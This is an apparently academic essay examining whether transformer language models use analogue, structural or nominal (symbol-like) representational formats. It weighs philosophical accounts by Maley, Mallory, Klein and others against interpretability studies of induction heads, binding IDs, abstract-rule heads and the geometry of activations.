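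Maley accepts much of this. He says that in brains and large language models, we have to study a candidate's downstream effects before we can establish that it represents anything. He and Mallory therefore both appeal to use to decide whether something is a representation, but only Mallory also appeals to it to decide which kind it is. This second appeal is worth keeping for neural networks, because it helps us work out whether interfering with a relation should change what the network does.

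Maley's thesis also has trouble with relations that aren't magnitudes. Against theories like his, Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) argue in *The Structure of Analog Representation* that a colour photograph, which represents hues by hues, is plainly analogue even though one hue isn't greater or less than another. The relation "is the capital of" raises the same problem. Suppose that an attention head's scores link each country in a text to its capital and that the network uses these scores to answer questions. This is structural representation by Shea's definition. Maley says that if a supposed structural representation preserves no magnitude relations, it either isn't a representation or is one of another type, perhaps symbolic. He can classify the scores as symbolic, but then analogue and structural representation no longer coincide as other philosophers use the terms.

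### Degrees of being analogue

Lee and colleagues think that a code can be more or less analogue, depending on the rule by which it assigns contents to vehicles. They imagine two maps that each use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. The first mapmaker follows the rule that darker means denser. The second assigns densities to shades one by one at random and happens to end up with the same pairs. Lee and colleagues count only the first map as analogue, even though the two maps look identical.

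They propose three measures. The first, mirroring, is the proportion of the code left after removing the fewest items needed to get an isomorphism. If a mapmaker follows the rule but swaps the contents of the two darkest shades, removing one shade and one density is enough, so the score is 0.99.

The second measure, purity, is the extent to which the variation among vehicles is ordered. Suppose a thermometer has 100 heights for temperature and three colours for cloud cover, which makes 300 possible vehicles. The ordering sorts these into 100 groups, and the three vehicles in each group differ only in colour. Purity is the number of ordered groups divided by the sum of that number and the number of unordered variants, so here it is 100/103, or about 0.97. The third measure, mass, is the number of groups, which is 100. A thermometer with ten heights and no colours would have perfect purity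 but a mass of only ten.

Lee and colleagues can also analyse each feature separately. On their account, the coloured thermometer represents temperature in a fully analogue way and cloud cover in a fully symbolic way. This supports Mallory's view that one vehicle can belong to codes in different formats. It doesn't support his separation of analogue from structural formats, because Lee and colleagues' measures apply equally to relations among whole vehicles and among the parts of one vehicle, such as the points of a photograph.

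We can't ask anyone which rule a trained network uses, but we can distinguish a rule from a list that happens to fit one by testing how the network handles a new representational vehicle, such as a new vector. An operation that takes a dot product will treat a vector halfway between "warm" and "hot" as an intermediate temperature. An operation that only recognises 100 stored vectors has no systematic response to a new one.

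### Formats without familiar names

The standard examples of nominal, analogue and structural codes are lanterns, thermometers and maps, respectively. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distrust such comparisons and instead identify a format with a computational profile, which consists of two sorts of constraint. Inner constraints limit the values that a vehicle can take. Outer constraints limit the values of some vehicles based on the values of others.

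They illustrate the idea with a toy action figure. A cheap figure's arms may stop at only three positions, and moving one leg may also move the other. The three positions are an inner constraint, and the linked legs are an outer one. We can describe both without saying what the figure depicts. Similarly, they describe place cells as a "partially connected stochastic array". Each cell can fire at several rates, and its firing makes certain rates more probable in some of the others. A paper map has no such probabilities. Nothing in this profile is specifically spatial, which makes it less surprising that the same cells also seem to take part in tasks unrelated to physical space.

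In a transformer, a token number can take any of a fixed set of values. Changing the number at one position doesn't change the numbers at other positions, so there are no outer constraints. The entries of an activation vector can take a wide range of values, but once a transformer has rescaled the vector to a standard length, there is an inner constraint, because a larger value in one entry means smaller values elsewhere.

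Attention shares have a strong outer constraint because they must add up to one. In "The capital of France is", "France" had 84 per cent of the attention, "capital" 11 and "is" 4. If we block "France", the scores for "capital" and "is" don't change, but their shares rise to 73 and 27 per cent. The scores before softmax lack this constraint, since one can rise while the others stay the same. Scores and shares could therefore count as two formats on the computational account, although Mallory would call both structural if the network used them to represent relations.

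These finer labels also help explain what the head can do. Because the shares add up to one, the head produces an average. If we ignore information about word order, the texts "hot" and "hot hot hot" give the head the same average at the last word, so it can't distinguish one occurrence from three. This constraint explains why the head is good at picking out a word but poor at counting without help. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo think such explanations are the reason to talk about formats at all.

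In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani give an example of how familiar labels can mislead. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. They took this to require a language-like format, and concluded that neural networks, which mostly lacked one, couldn't explain human thought. Later networks came close to this kind of competence through many soft constraints. These push towards an outcome without strictly requiring it, which is not how sentences or pictures work.

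However, a computational profile leaves out the mapping from vehicles to contents, which the notion of format needs. Suppose we reassign the toy values so that −1 means "hot", 0 means "cold" and 1 means "warm". The profile is the same, because each vehicle can still take the same three values and the constraints between vehicles haven't changed, but the values no longer follow the order of temperatures. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo could reply that the old operations will now give wrong results, and that a network that still succeeds must use different ones. That is true, but we can't say why the results are wrong without mentioning the contents. The profile determines which transformations are possible, but we still need the mapping to explain why a given transformation is useful.

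Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo want a theory of formats to avoid divisions that are too coarse or too fine, but inner and outer constraints alone don't determine how finely to divide profiles. Two heads would have different profiles even if they differed only in the number of entries in their keys. It is reasonable to ignore such differences unless they help to explain why the network can do one task and not another, as the sum-to-one constraint does. Mallory's three formats then remain as broad families, and a transformer may contain several members of each.

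### Lists and trees

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues for the more negative conclusion that transformers don't process language the way we do, because they lack the right sort of format. He published it as an archived draft and says he is "not entirely happy with it", though he stands by the general argument.

Klein defines formats as computer scientists define types of data, by what we can do to them and what stays the same when we do it. Sets, which Klein calls "sublinear", have no order, and adding a member that a set already has changes nothing. Lists, which Klein calls "linear", have an order, and adding an item always makes a new list. "Supralinear" formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a single ordering of their items. For example, in a list of the words in "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is the noun nearest to the verb, but in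 a grammatical tree "to the cabinet" attaches to "keys", which makes "keys" the subject and explains why the verb is plural. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs supralinear formats, starting with Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument against models of grammar that only move from one word to the next.

He then looks for properties of transformers that hold whatever their weights are. One is that reordering the input vectors only reorders the outputs, if we ignore the mask that hides later words. For example, the toy attention head computed the mixture (0.44, 1) for the last word of "cold warm hot", and it would compute the same mixture for the last word of "warm cold hot". Real transformers do distinguish these texts, because they also receive information about word order. Klein's point is that the vectors themselves carry this information, and the basic operations don't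 depend on how the vectors are ordered.

The other property, which Klein calls substring invariance, comes from the mask. In most language models, the mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The first four words of "When lions eat humans they get a bad" therefore have the same activations as "When lions eat humans" on its own, apart from negligible differences in some implementations.

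The mask imposes an order on the positions, so Klein accepts that the format is at least linear. To argue that it is also at most linear, he compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant." In the first sentence, "fish" is a verb. In the second, it is a noun, because you are a giant relative to fish. A reader can't tell which it is until after "you", but the mask keeps later words from affecting the activations at "fish", so they are the same in both sentences. If building a grammatical tree means attaching later information to earlier words, Klein says, the mask prevents it.

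He admits that a later position could carry the whole tree up to that point, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this, and later positions would have to carry more and more as the text grew. He also thinks the lack of built-in structure explains why transformers are so versatile. Earlier networks for images had connections designed for space, and recurrent networks had connections designed for sequences, whereas transformers learn the structure of each domain in training.

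Substring invariance is weaker evidence than Klein suggests. A program that parses sentences by reading one word at a time and building a tree in memory will go through the same first four states whatever the fifth word is. Klein notes that any automaton's sequence of states has this property, and his definition of an automaton includes machines with unlimited memory. The property therefore can't show that a system lacks trees. Human brains have the property too, since what we read now can't change the state our brains were in two words ago.

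A transformer could also spread a grammatical tree across positions, recording each link between two words at the later word. In "the keys to the cabinet", the vector at "keys" could record a link to the first "the", and the vector at "to" a link to "keys". No earlier vector has to change, and a head at a later position could follow the links back. In the fishing sentences, the vector at "need" or "giant" could record how to read "fish". A fixed-size vector might not hold all the links of a word that has many, and following a long chain of links takes several layers. The architecture permits such a format, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

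Klein calls a format "derived" if a program builds it from simpler ones. For example, a graph can be built from ordinary tables and operations that keep the tables consistent. If training produced attention heads that reliably recorded and followed grammatical links, the result would be a derived supralinear format by his own standard.

### Shortcuts

Klein also has to explain how transformers could produce such good text with only a linear format. He draws on work by Liu and colleagues (2022) on automata, which are simple machines that read symbols one at a time and change state according to fixed rules. Take a light switch that starts off and flips whenever it reads a 1. Given 0 1 1 0 1, it goes through the states off, on, off, off, on. We could find these states by following the switch step by step. We could also count the 1s up to each position, for all positions at once, because the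 light is on exactly when that count is odd. A parallel calculation like this, which gives the same states in far fewer steps, is called a shortcut.

As Klein reports, Liu and colleagues show that such shortcuts exist for a great many automata and that transformers are well suited to learning them. They rely on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's theorem that a cascade of very simple automata can imitate any finite one. Klein suggests that a language model calculates the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text. That automaton needn't resemble whatever produces language in us. Chomsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerned sentences of unlimited length, while a transformer handles only texts up to a fixed length.

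For support, Klein translates the activations of the first GPT model into words, layer by layer. By the last layer, the input sentence has disappeared, and each position shows a prediction of the next word. We would expect this if the network were calculating a sequence of states. However, the translation shows only which vocabulary item each activation best matches. An activation could match a predicted next word and also carry grammatical links in directions that the translation doesn't pick up.

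### Whether Klein and Mallory disagree

Klein and Mallory both discuss the format of a transformer's representations, but they mostly ask different questions. Klein asks how the vectors at different positions are organised, and treats each vector as a single item. Mallory asks how differences in the vectors, and in the relations between them, correspond to differences in content. Hourly thermometer readings form a list, and each reading in the list is an analogue representation. Similarly, a transformer could have a linear format in Klein's sense and all three of Mallory's formats.

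Klein and Mallory come closer to a real disagreement over attention. Klein says that the basic operations give no pair of vectors a special relationship, while Mallory says that attention heads make relations between particular vectors available for use. Both are right, because the architecture treats all permitted pairs alike, but the trained weights give some pairs much higher scores than others for a given text. Klein would attribute this to the vectors' content, not their format. But if later computation depends on which pairs score highly, the scores act as links in a graph, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't count as part of the trained network's format.

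Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Klein says little about this, but the properties he relies on still hold, because the longer text is still a sequence and new words don't change earlier activations. Writing out reasoning changes what the model can compute, though, because each time it writes a word and reads it back, it runs through all its layers again. The number of steps it can take one after another therefore grows with the text. In the light switch example, the model could write "off, on, off, off, on" and would no longer need a shortcut.

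Written-out reasoning can also contain structure that the activations at earlier positions couldn't. After "To fish, you need a rod", a model might write that "fish" is a verb here, and later positions could then use that statement. It could also write a sentence with brackets that show its grammatical tree. The brackets form a linear string, but a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can build trees using a linear string of symbols on its tape. So even if Klein is right about the basic format, that format limits a model much less when the model writes out its reasoning. His comparison between transformers and automata without memory also fits less well, since the written text serves as a memory of limited length.

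### What to look for inside a model

Mallory's disagreement with Maley suggests two experiments. In the first, we shift an activation along its temperature direction while holding all the attention scores at their original values. In the second, we overwrite an attention score and leave the activations alone. On Mallory's view, we should expect places in a network where only the first change affects the answer, because the network uses an ordered code without comparing its vehicles. Maley can accept that result, but his restriction to magnitudes implies that any relation a network uses in a structural code should have a greater and a less. If overwriting the score that links "Paris" to "France" changed the model's answer about capitals in the predicted way, he would have to call that code symbolic or give up the restriction.

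Maley also has a way to tell a two-valued code from an analogue code so coarse that it looks two-valued. At a supermarket checkout, a sensor may stop the conveyor belt when a carton breaks a beam of light, or when the carton's distance from the sensor falls below some threshold. Both sensors output only "stop" or "go", but the second measures a distance that it could output more finely. Inside a model, we could look for activations that fall between "singular" and "plural". These would have to occur naturally and correspond to something intermediate in the content. Creating one artificially and finding that the output changes smoothly wouldn't be enough, since almost any network's output does.

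If Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo are right that a format's constraints are independent of its subject matter, we might expect a network to use the same components for different subjects that need the same transformation, as the brain seems to do with place cells. Researchers could find the heads that a model uses to decide which of two dates is later, disable them, and check whether the model also gets worse at deciding which of two mountains is higher. If the model used separate components for each subject, the account could still be true, but profiles would be less useful for predicting what a component does.

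Klein's view is the easiest to test. In "The spy saw the man with the telescope", either the spy or the man could have the telescope. Researchers could take the activation at "telescope" from a story in which the man has the telescope, insert it into a story in which the spy has the telescope, and ask the model who was holding it. If the answer changed, that would suggest that the activation at "telescope" encodes a link to "man", provided that it doesn't simply encode the word "man" itself. To show that the model uses a tree, the method would also have to work for nested phrases and new words. Research on whether distances between activations match distances in grammatical trees is also relevant.

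Klein's positive proposal needs a different test. In the light-switch task, a network that follows the switch step by step would need about one layer for each symbol, and the correct states would appear in earlier layers for early positions than for later ones. A network that uses a shortcut could have the states for the whole string ready at about the same layer. The second pattern would support Klein's account of how transformers get by with few layers, but it wouldn't show that they lack trees, since a shortcut could also calculate the states of a machine that builds trees.

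## Evidence for codes in which only sameness counts

Token numbers are nominal, but the network uses them only to look up embedding rows, so everything after the lookup could still be graded. Can a network use a continuous space to build a code in which only sameness and difference matter, and do language models do this?

### Regions that act as symbols

Shea explains how a model could have such a code. Suppose the activations at some layer can fall anywhere in a space, but later layers divide that space into ten regions and respond in the same way to every point within a region. The distance between two activations in the same region then has no effect on later layers. Each region fits a definition of "symbol" that Shea takes from the machine-learning researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, on which the only thing that matters about an instance of a symbol is whether it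 is identical to other instances. They used the definition to contrast symbols with the activations of neural networks. Shea agrees that those activations are usually organised, but he thinks that regions can be an exception.

Softmax gives a transformer one way of making such regions. If an attention head divides its attention between two earlier positions, and the first position's score exceeds the second's by g, the first gets a share of 1/(1 + e^−g). When g falls from 10 to 8, that share falls from 0.99995 to 0.9997, which hardly changes the head's output. When g falls by the same amount from 1 to −1, the share falls from 0.73 to 0.27. A head with large scores therefore responds almost identically across wide stretches of the space, and its response changes sharply near the boundaries. The response is never completely flat, so these regions are only approximately symbols.

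Shea also describes codes that are partly nominal and partly graded. Clusters of activations might represent categories of object, while a point's position within its cluster represents the object's size. The code for size is graded, but the code for category is nominal, because how the network should treat points in one cluster has no bearing on how it should treat points in another. In his example of recognised individuals lined up by dominance, the graded part is the order of the clusters.

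These cases make the evidence harder to interpret. A code may still be nominal when some differences within a cluster matter, because those differences may carry a separate content. Neat clusters in a plot don't establish that a code is nominal either. Shea reproduces such a plot from a network that classifies pictures of clothing, but whether differences within a cluster count depends only on the later layers.

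### Spelling

The nominal code at the input can affect what a model gets right. In 2024, chatbots often counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. A tokeniser may split the word into "straw" and "berry", and the network receives only the tokens' ID numbers. "Berry" and "ferry" differ by one letter, but their ID numbers may be no closer than those of "berry" and "parliament". A model therefore has to learn spelling from other evidence in its training text, such as passages that spell words out.

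Letter counting is a poor test of models in 2026. A model that writes out its reasoning can first spell the word with a separate token for each letter and then count the tokens. The strawberry question is also so well known that the correct answer is probably in the training text. A model's answer may show whether it has learned something about spelling, but it doesn't show the format of anything after the lookup.

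### Copying words and copying meanings

Copying a string of random tokens is a better place to look, since the string has no meaning that could help. Attention heads called induction heads make such copying possible. If "ax" followed "w" earlier in the text and "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have induction heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which a tokeniser may cut into "w", "ax" and "wing".

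To find both kinds of head, they wrote prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens. They then scrambled the first occurrence so that there was nothing to copy, and restored one head's output at a time from the intact prompt, at the position just before the word began again. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, which was two steps away, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured only the next one. The highest-ranking heads on the two measures overlapped little in any of the four models, which had about seven or eight billion parameters each.

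Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token-copying heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate or produce synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the concept-copying heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either kind disabled, presumably because the other kind was enough. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but Pythia's results were less clear when the token-copying heads were disabled.

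With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied exactly. For example, "comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines". The concept-copying heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. When the researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

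A nominal code would be enough for copying nonsense, because the head only has to get the right token. But a graded code with fine enough resolution would also work, and disabling a head doesn't show which code it used. The model's mistakes are better evidence. Writing "on" for "to" keeps the meaning roughly the same, as we'd expect from an organised code, in which small errors in the vehicle cause small errors in the content. We could look for the same pattern in the token route by weakening its heads instead of disabling them. If the model then confused "berry" with "ferry" more often than with "parliament", the code wouldn't be purely nominal.

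There is some reason to expect such errors. A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), multiplies a word's activation by a matrix built from the strongest concept-copying or token-copying heads, to pick out the part of the activation that those heads would pass on. In the concept subspace, adding and subtracting vectors works well for capital cities, as in "Athens minus Greece plus Japan gives Tokyo". In the token subspace, it works well for changes in form, such as "quick" to "quickly". It works for plural nouns in both subspaces, but for plural verbs only in the token subspace.

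A single vector can turn many adjectives into adverbs in the token subspace, so the subspace must have some order beyond marking tokens as different from one another. However, the researchers did this arithmetic themselves, and the model may not use that order when it copies a token, so its copying could still be nominal by Shea's test.

### Labels for arbitrary pairs

Models also need something like labels when a text pairs things arbitrarily. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which two people live in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand, and its weights can't already contain this connection because the text has only just introduced it.

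Their hypothesis was that the model adds a label, or "binding ID", to both members of a pair. The activation at the k-th country a would then be

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) carries the country and b(k) carries the label. The activation at the k-th person would be a similar sum, with its own vector for the same label. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

The sum makes it possible to change a label without changing the country. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the countries cancelled out. They used this difference to swap the two countries' labels in LLaMA-30b. The model's accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because it now gave Bob's city for Alice and Alice's city for Bob. Swapping the people's labels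 had the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The double swap is like renumbering a vocabulary and moving the embedding rows to match. The labels change, but the same things still share a label, so the answers stay the same. Labels also transferred between tasks. In a version with three pairs, where guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent and labels from a task about fruits gave 80, compared with 88 for the capitals task's own labels. These results fit a nominal code, although the model used another mechanism in a question-answering task.

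They then tested whether the model confuses nearby labels. They removed the label information from two pairs in LLaMA-13b, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new labels, keeping one fixed and varying the other over a plane. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two labels were close, but the model did well when they were far apart, even with labels the researchers had made by combining the model's own.

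So the labels are graded, in that the model can tell some apart more easily than others. This rules out the simplest version of Shea's regions, in which fixed boundaries divide the space and each region is one symbol. Here almost any two labels in the plane work if they are far enough apart.

An analogue code requires similar vehicles to carry similar contents. The confusion of nearby labels is evidence only about the vehicles, so it doesn't show that the labels are an analogue code. On a bad telephone line, we confuse "Pam" with "Sam" more easily than with "Zadie", but the people called Pam and Sam needn't be alike. To learn about the contents, we need to check whether labels for neighbouring pairs in the text are also neighbours in the space.

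### Near misses in a list

Longer lists provide some evidence on this. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and asked what Tim loves. A model could use position and take whatever goes with the fourth name. It could also use what the paper calls the lexical mechanism and look for the group that contains "Tim".

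The lexical mechanism can't explain how a model answers "Who loves tea?", because the mask keeps information about "tea" from reaching the earlier word "Tim". For such questions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a "reflexive" mechanism, in which the model retrieves a pointer to the word "Tim" and then uses it to find that word in the text.

To separate the mechanisms, they took the activation at the last token of another prompt and inserted it into the original run. The other prompt read "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asked what Ann loves. If the inserted activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original list. If it carries a pointer to the other prompt's answer, the model should answer "pie".

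All three influenced the answers. Position worked well at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle of a list of 20 it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in a small Gemma model. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position. The researchers summarised the pattern with a formula for the score of the i-th group:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

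Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, name and pointer, and the w's are weights. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the Gemma model's answers in one task. Replacing the bell curve with a single sharp peak reduced this to 0.85. A sharp peak for position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The general pattern also appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

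The positional part of the formula behaves like an analogue code. The seventh group is near the eighth in the text, and an activation that indicates the seventh often leads the model to the eighth. So when a model finds the answer by position, its labels are graded in content as well as in vehicle.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms look nominal because the square brackets test only for sameness, but the brackets show only that these signals don't spread to neighbours in the list. A code for names might still spread to similar names, for example from "Ann" to "Anna". Similar names could be anywhere in a list, so averaging over many lists would hide this spread.

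Another experiment has a similar limit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted a pointer to "cod" into a run whose text didn't mention cod. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they made the insertion one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer. They conclude that the earlier activation contains a pointer rather than the word. If that text had included another fish, they could have checked whether the pointer to "cod" led to it. A pure label for "cod" shouldn't favour other fish, but a graded code for meaning might.

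### Separating labels from a coarse scale

An abrupt jump in a model's answers doesn't show that a code is nominal, because a coarse analogue code also produces jumps. The thermometer that moved in one-centimetre steps, for example, jumped at every degree. If there are at least three labels, though, we can test whether they come in an order.

Suppose a text pairs Alice, Bob and Carol with three cities. The three labels might lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, or at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. On the line, Bob's label is halfway between Alice's and Carol's. In the triangle, the point halfway between Alice's and Carol's labels is 0.5 from each of them but about 0.87 from Bob's. The corners of the triangle, like one-hot vectors, have no order.

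Researchers could move Alice's label towards Carol's in small steps, leave the cities' labels alone, and ask the model at each step where Alice lives. If the labels form a coarse scale, the answer should change from Alice's city to Bob's and then to Carol's. If they are true labels, it should change from Alice's city to Carol's, perhaps with some confusion in between but no preference for Bob's. Since the network may never produce the intermediate labels itself, researchers could check the result against the mistakes that models make without intervention. If the labels form a scale, models should mistake Alice for Bob more often than for Carol.

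The straight path could miss Bob's label if the scale is curved. A second intervention avoids this problem by permuting the labels of all three people and giving their cities the matching new labels. Questions about who lives where should then get the same answers whether or not the labels form a scale. But if the model also uses the labels to answer questions about who came first in the text, those answers should change. That result would make the labels one of Shea's mixed cases, nominal for matching people to cities and graded for order. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap tested only the matching and used two pairs.

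### Heads that handle variables

The most ambitious claim about symbols concerns abstract rules. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two triples of random words that followed either the pattern ABA or ABB. The model completed a third triple correctly 95 per cent of the time. For example, the correct completion of "hat pen" after "dog cup dog" and "sun key sun" is "hat". The words differ from problem to problem, so the model can't rely on associations between them.

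Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each complete triple with the two words before it, and mark it as an A if it matches the first or a B if it matches the second. These heads pass on the position of the matching word rather than the word itself. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. "Retrieval heads" then find the word that plays this role in the unfinished triple.

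To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles. "Dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" both end in "dog", which is an A in the first triple and a B in the second. Moving the early heads' outputs at this word from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer towards the other rule. The word's identity can't explain this shift, because it is the same in both prompts. Disabling any of the three kinds of head quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while getting the same effect with the model's other heads required disabling almost all of them.

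The outputs of the early and middle heads were similar whenever the role was the same, even if the words differed. The outputs also retained some information about the words, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the variables aren't perfectly abstract, and suggest that this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. If so, the remaining differences between instances of A affect later processing, and A is only approximately a symbol in LeCun and colleagues' sense.

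A more basic problem is that the task has only two roles. Any two points lie on a line, and without a third we can't test whether one lies between the others. The results show that the model represents roles separately from particular words, which is an important part of what people mean by "symbolic", but they can't show whether A and B are labels or two values on a scale.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such roles appear. They trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one example triple. To measure whether a network used abstract roles, they averaged its activations at the last word of that triple for each rule, then swapped one average for the other. The "flip rate" is how often this swap made the network give the other rule's answer.

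The flip rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100 per cent after training on 100,000. The networks trained on 200 examples hadn't learned to generalise, but some other networks also had a low flip rate even though they could solve new problems of the same kind. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, a network could reach 95 per cent accuracy with a flip rate of only 5 per cent. Training on ten rules raised the flip rate to 95 per cent, and much longer training on two rules eventually raised it sharply too. Li and Webb think these networks first relied on statistics about particular tokens. Two networks can therefore do equally well on ordinary tests when only one uses abstract roles.

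In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B during training. As the share of such tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to nearly zero. Abstract roles seem to develop when the data make it hard to succeed by learning about each token separately.

These codes don't depend on attention. A plain feed-forward network that received all the words at once had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though Li and Webb don't yet know how it implements the roles. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3-70B does, but applied the rule by rotating activations, without the other two kinds of head found in Llama3-70B.

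Swapping one average for another replaces the whole role at once, so it can't show whether the network codes the role as a label or as a value on a scale. But some of the ten rules, such as ABCBA, have a third role. If researchers could isolate a vector for each role in networks trained on these rules, they could move an activation from A towards C in small steps and see whether the network treats it as a B along the way.

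## Evidence for graded codes in activation geometry

Under the linear representation hypothesis, which many interpretability researchers assume, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along that direction gives the concept's strength. Temperature worked this way in the toy vocabulary. If every concept did, nearly everything after the token lookup would be in one graded format, and Mallory could point only to attention scores as something different.

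Researchers have meant several things by "linear". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, list three. A concept might be the direction shared by the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". It might be whatever a linear probe measures. Or it might be the vector we add to an activation to change the output, for example from English to French. They show how these ideas are connected at the model's last step. Let λ be the final activation and γ(y) the vector for word y. Their dot product is the word's score before softmax, so

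log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction, that direction determines the odds for every pair, up to a scale factor. Adding a fixed vector to λ then adds a fixed amount to the log odds. If adding the vector once changes the odds of "queen" over "king" from 1:1 to 3:1, adding it again changes them to 9:1.

As in an analogue code, equal steps in the vehicle produce equal steps in what it controls, which is how strongly the model favours one word over another, such as "queen" over "king". Nothing is halfway between a king and a queen, so the code is graded for the probability of a yes-or-no content. Park and colleagues restrict their formal account to concepts with two values. A direction for temperature or date would be graded in a stronger sense, because the content itself comes in degrees.

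The hypothesis also doesn't specify how later layers use a direction. If they respond only to whether an activation is past some threshold, the code is nominal for practical purposes. Training also doesn't fix the angles between directions, because other parts of the network can undo a stretch of the vectors, as in the toy vocabulary. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles. A plot that uses ordinary distances and angles reflects a different choice, and the model's outputs don't favour either one.

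### Colours, places and dates

Some early evidence concerned contents that come in degrees, such as colour. In 2021, as Williams reports, Abdou and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early transformers trained on text. They compared the models' activations for colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for perceived colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

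Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and artworks, along with news headlines, through Llama-2 and Pythia models. Linear probes recovered latitude, longitude and date fairly accurately for names not used to fit them, and more flexible probes did little better. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole region during fitting, the probes did worse on that region, though still better than chance. Williams says Gurnee and Tegmark trained the language models, but they trained only the probes.

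A linear probe needs to be tested on names it wasn't fitted to. Suppose a model gave each of a thousand cities its own one-hot vector. A probe could fit the cities' longitudes perfectly by giving each entry its own weight, but it could fit a thousand random numbers just as well, and it would have no basis for predicting the longitude of a new city. Success on new cities therefore suggests that the activations vary systematically with longitude. It doesn't show that the model uses this pattern, or whether the activations represent the places themselves or only how people write about them.

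Latitude and longitude can be two separate directions, so these results fit the linear representation hypothesis. More recent work has found shapes that fit the hypothesis less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours, and found curves and curved surfaces. Researchers call these "feature manifolds", although Bhalla and colleagues admit the word is "partly hope". The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

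They also moved activations from the average for one value towards the average for another. As they did so, the model's answers changed smoothly, both when it had to name a colour from its hexadecimal code and when it had to describe a temperature in words. This is better evidence than a probe provides that the model uses the geometry, but the intermediate activations were artificial, and the model may never use such activations on its own. Research on the days of the week has examined this problem most closely.

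### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, so placing them in order along one direction separates two neighbours. If Monday were at 1 and Sunday at 7, they would be farther apart than any other pair. If the days were instead evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each would be about 0.87 from both its neighbours, 1.56 from the days two away and 1.95 from the days three away.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a multidimensional shape in activation space counts as one feature rather than several. If latitude and longitude vary independently, we can treat them as two features. A one-hot code for dog breeds can also be split into separate features, because only one entry is active at a time. A circle can't be split in either way. Its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values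 for the vertical one, so the two aren't independent, and at most points both are nonzero, so they aren't active one at a time. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

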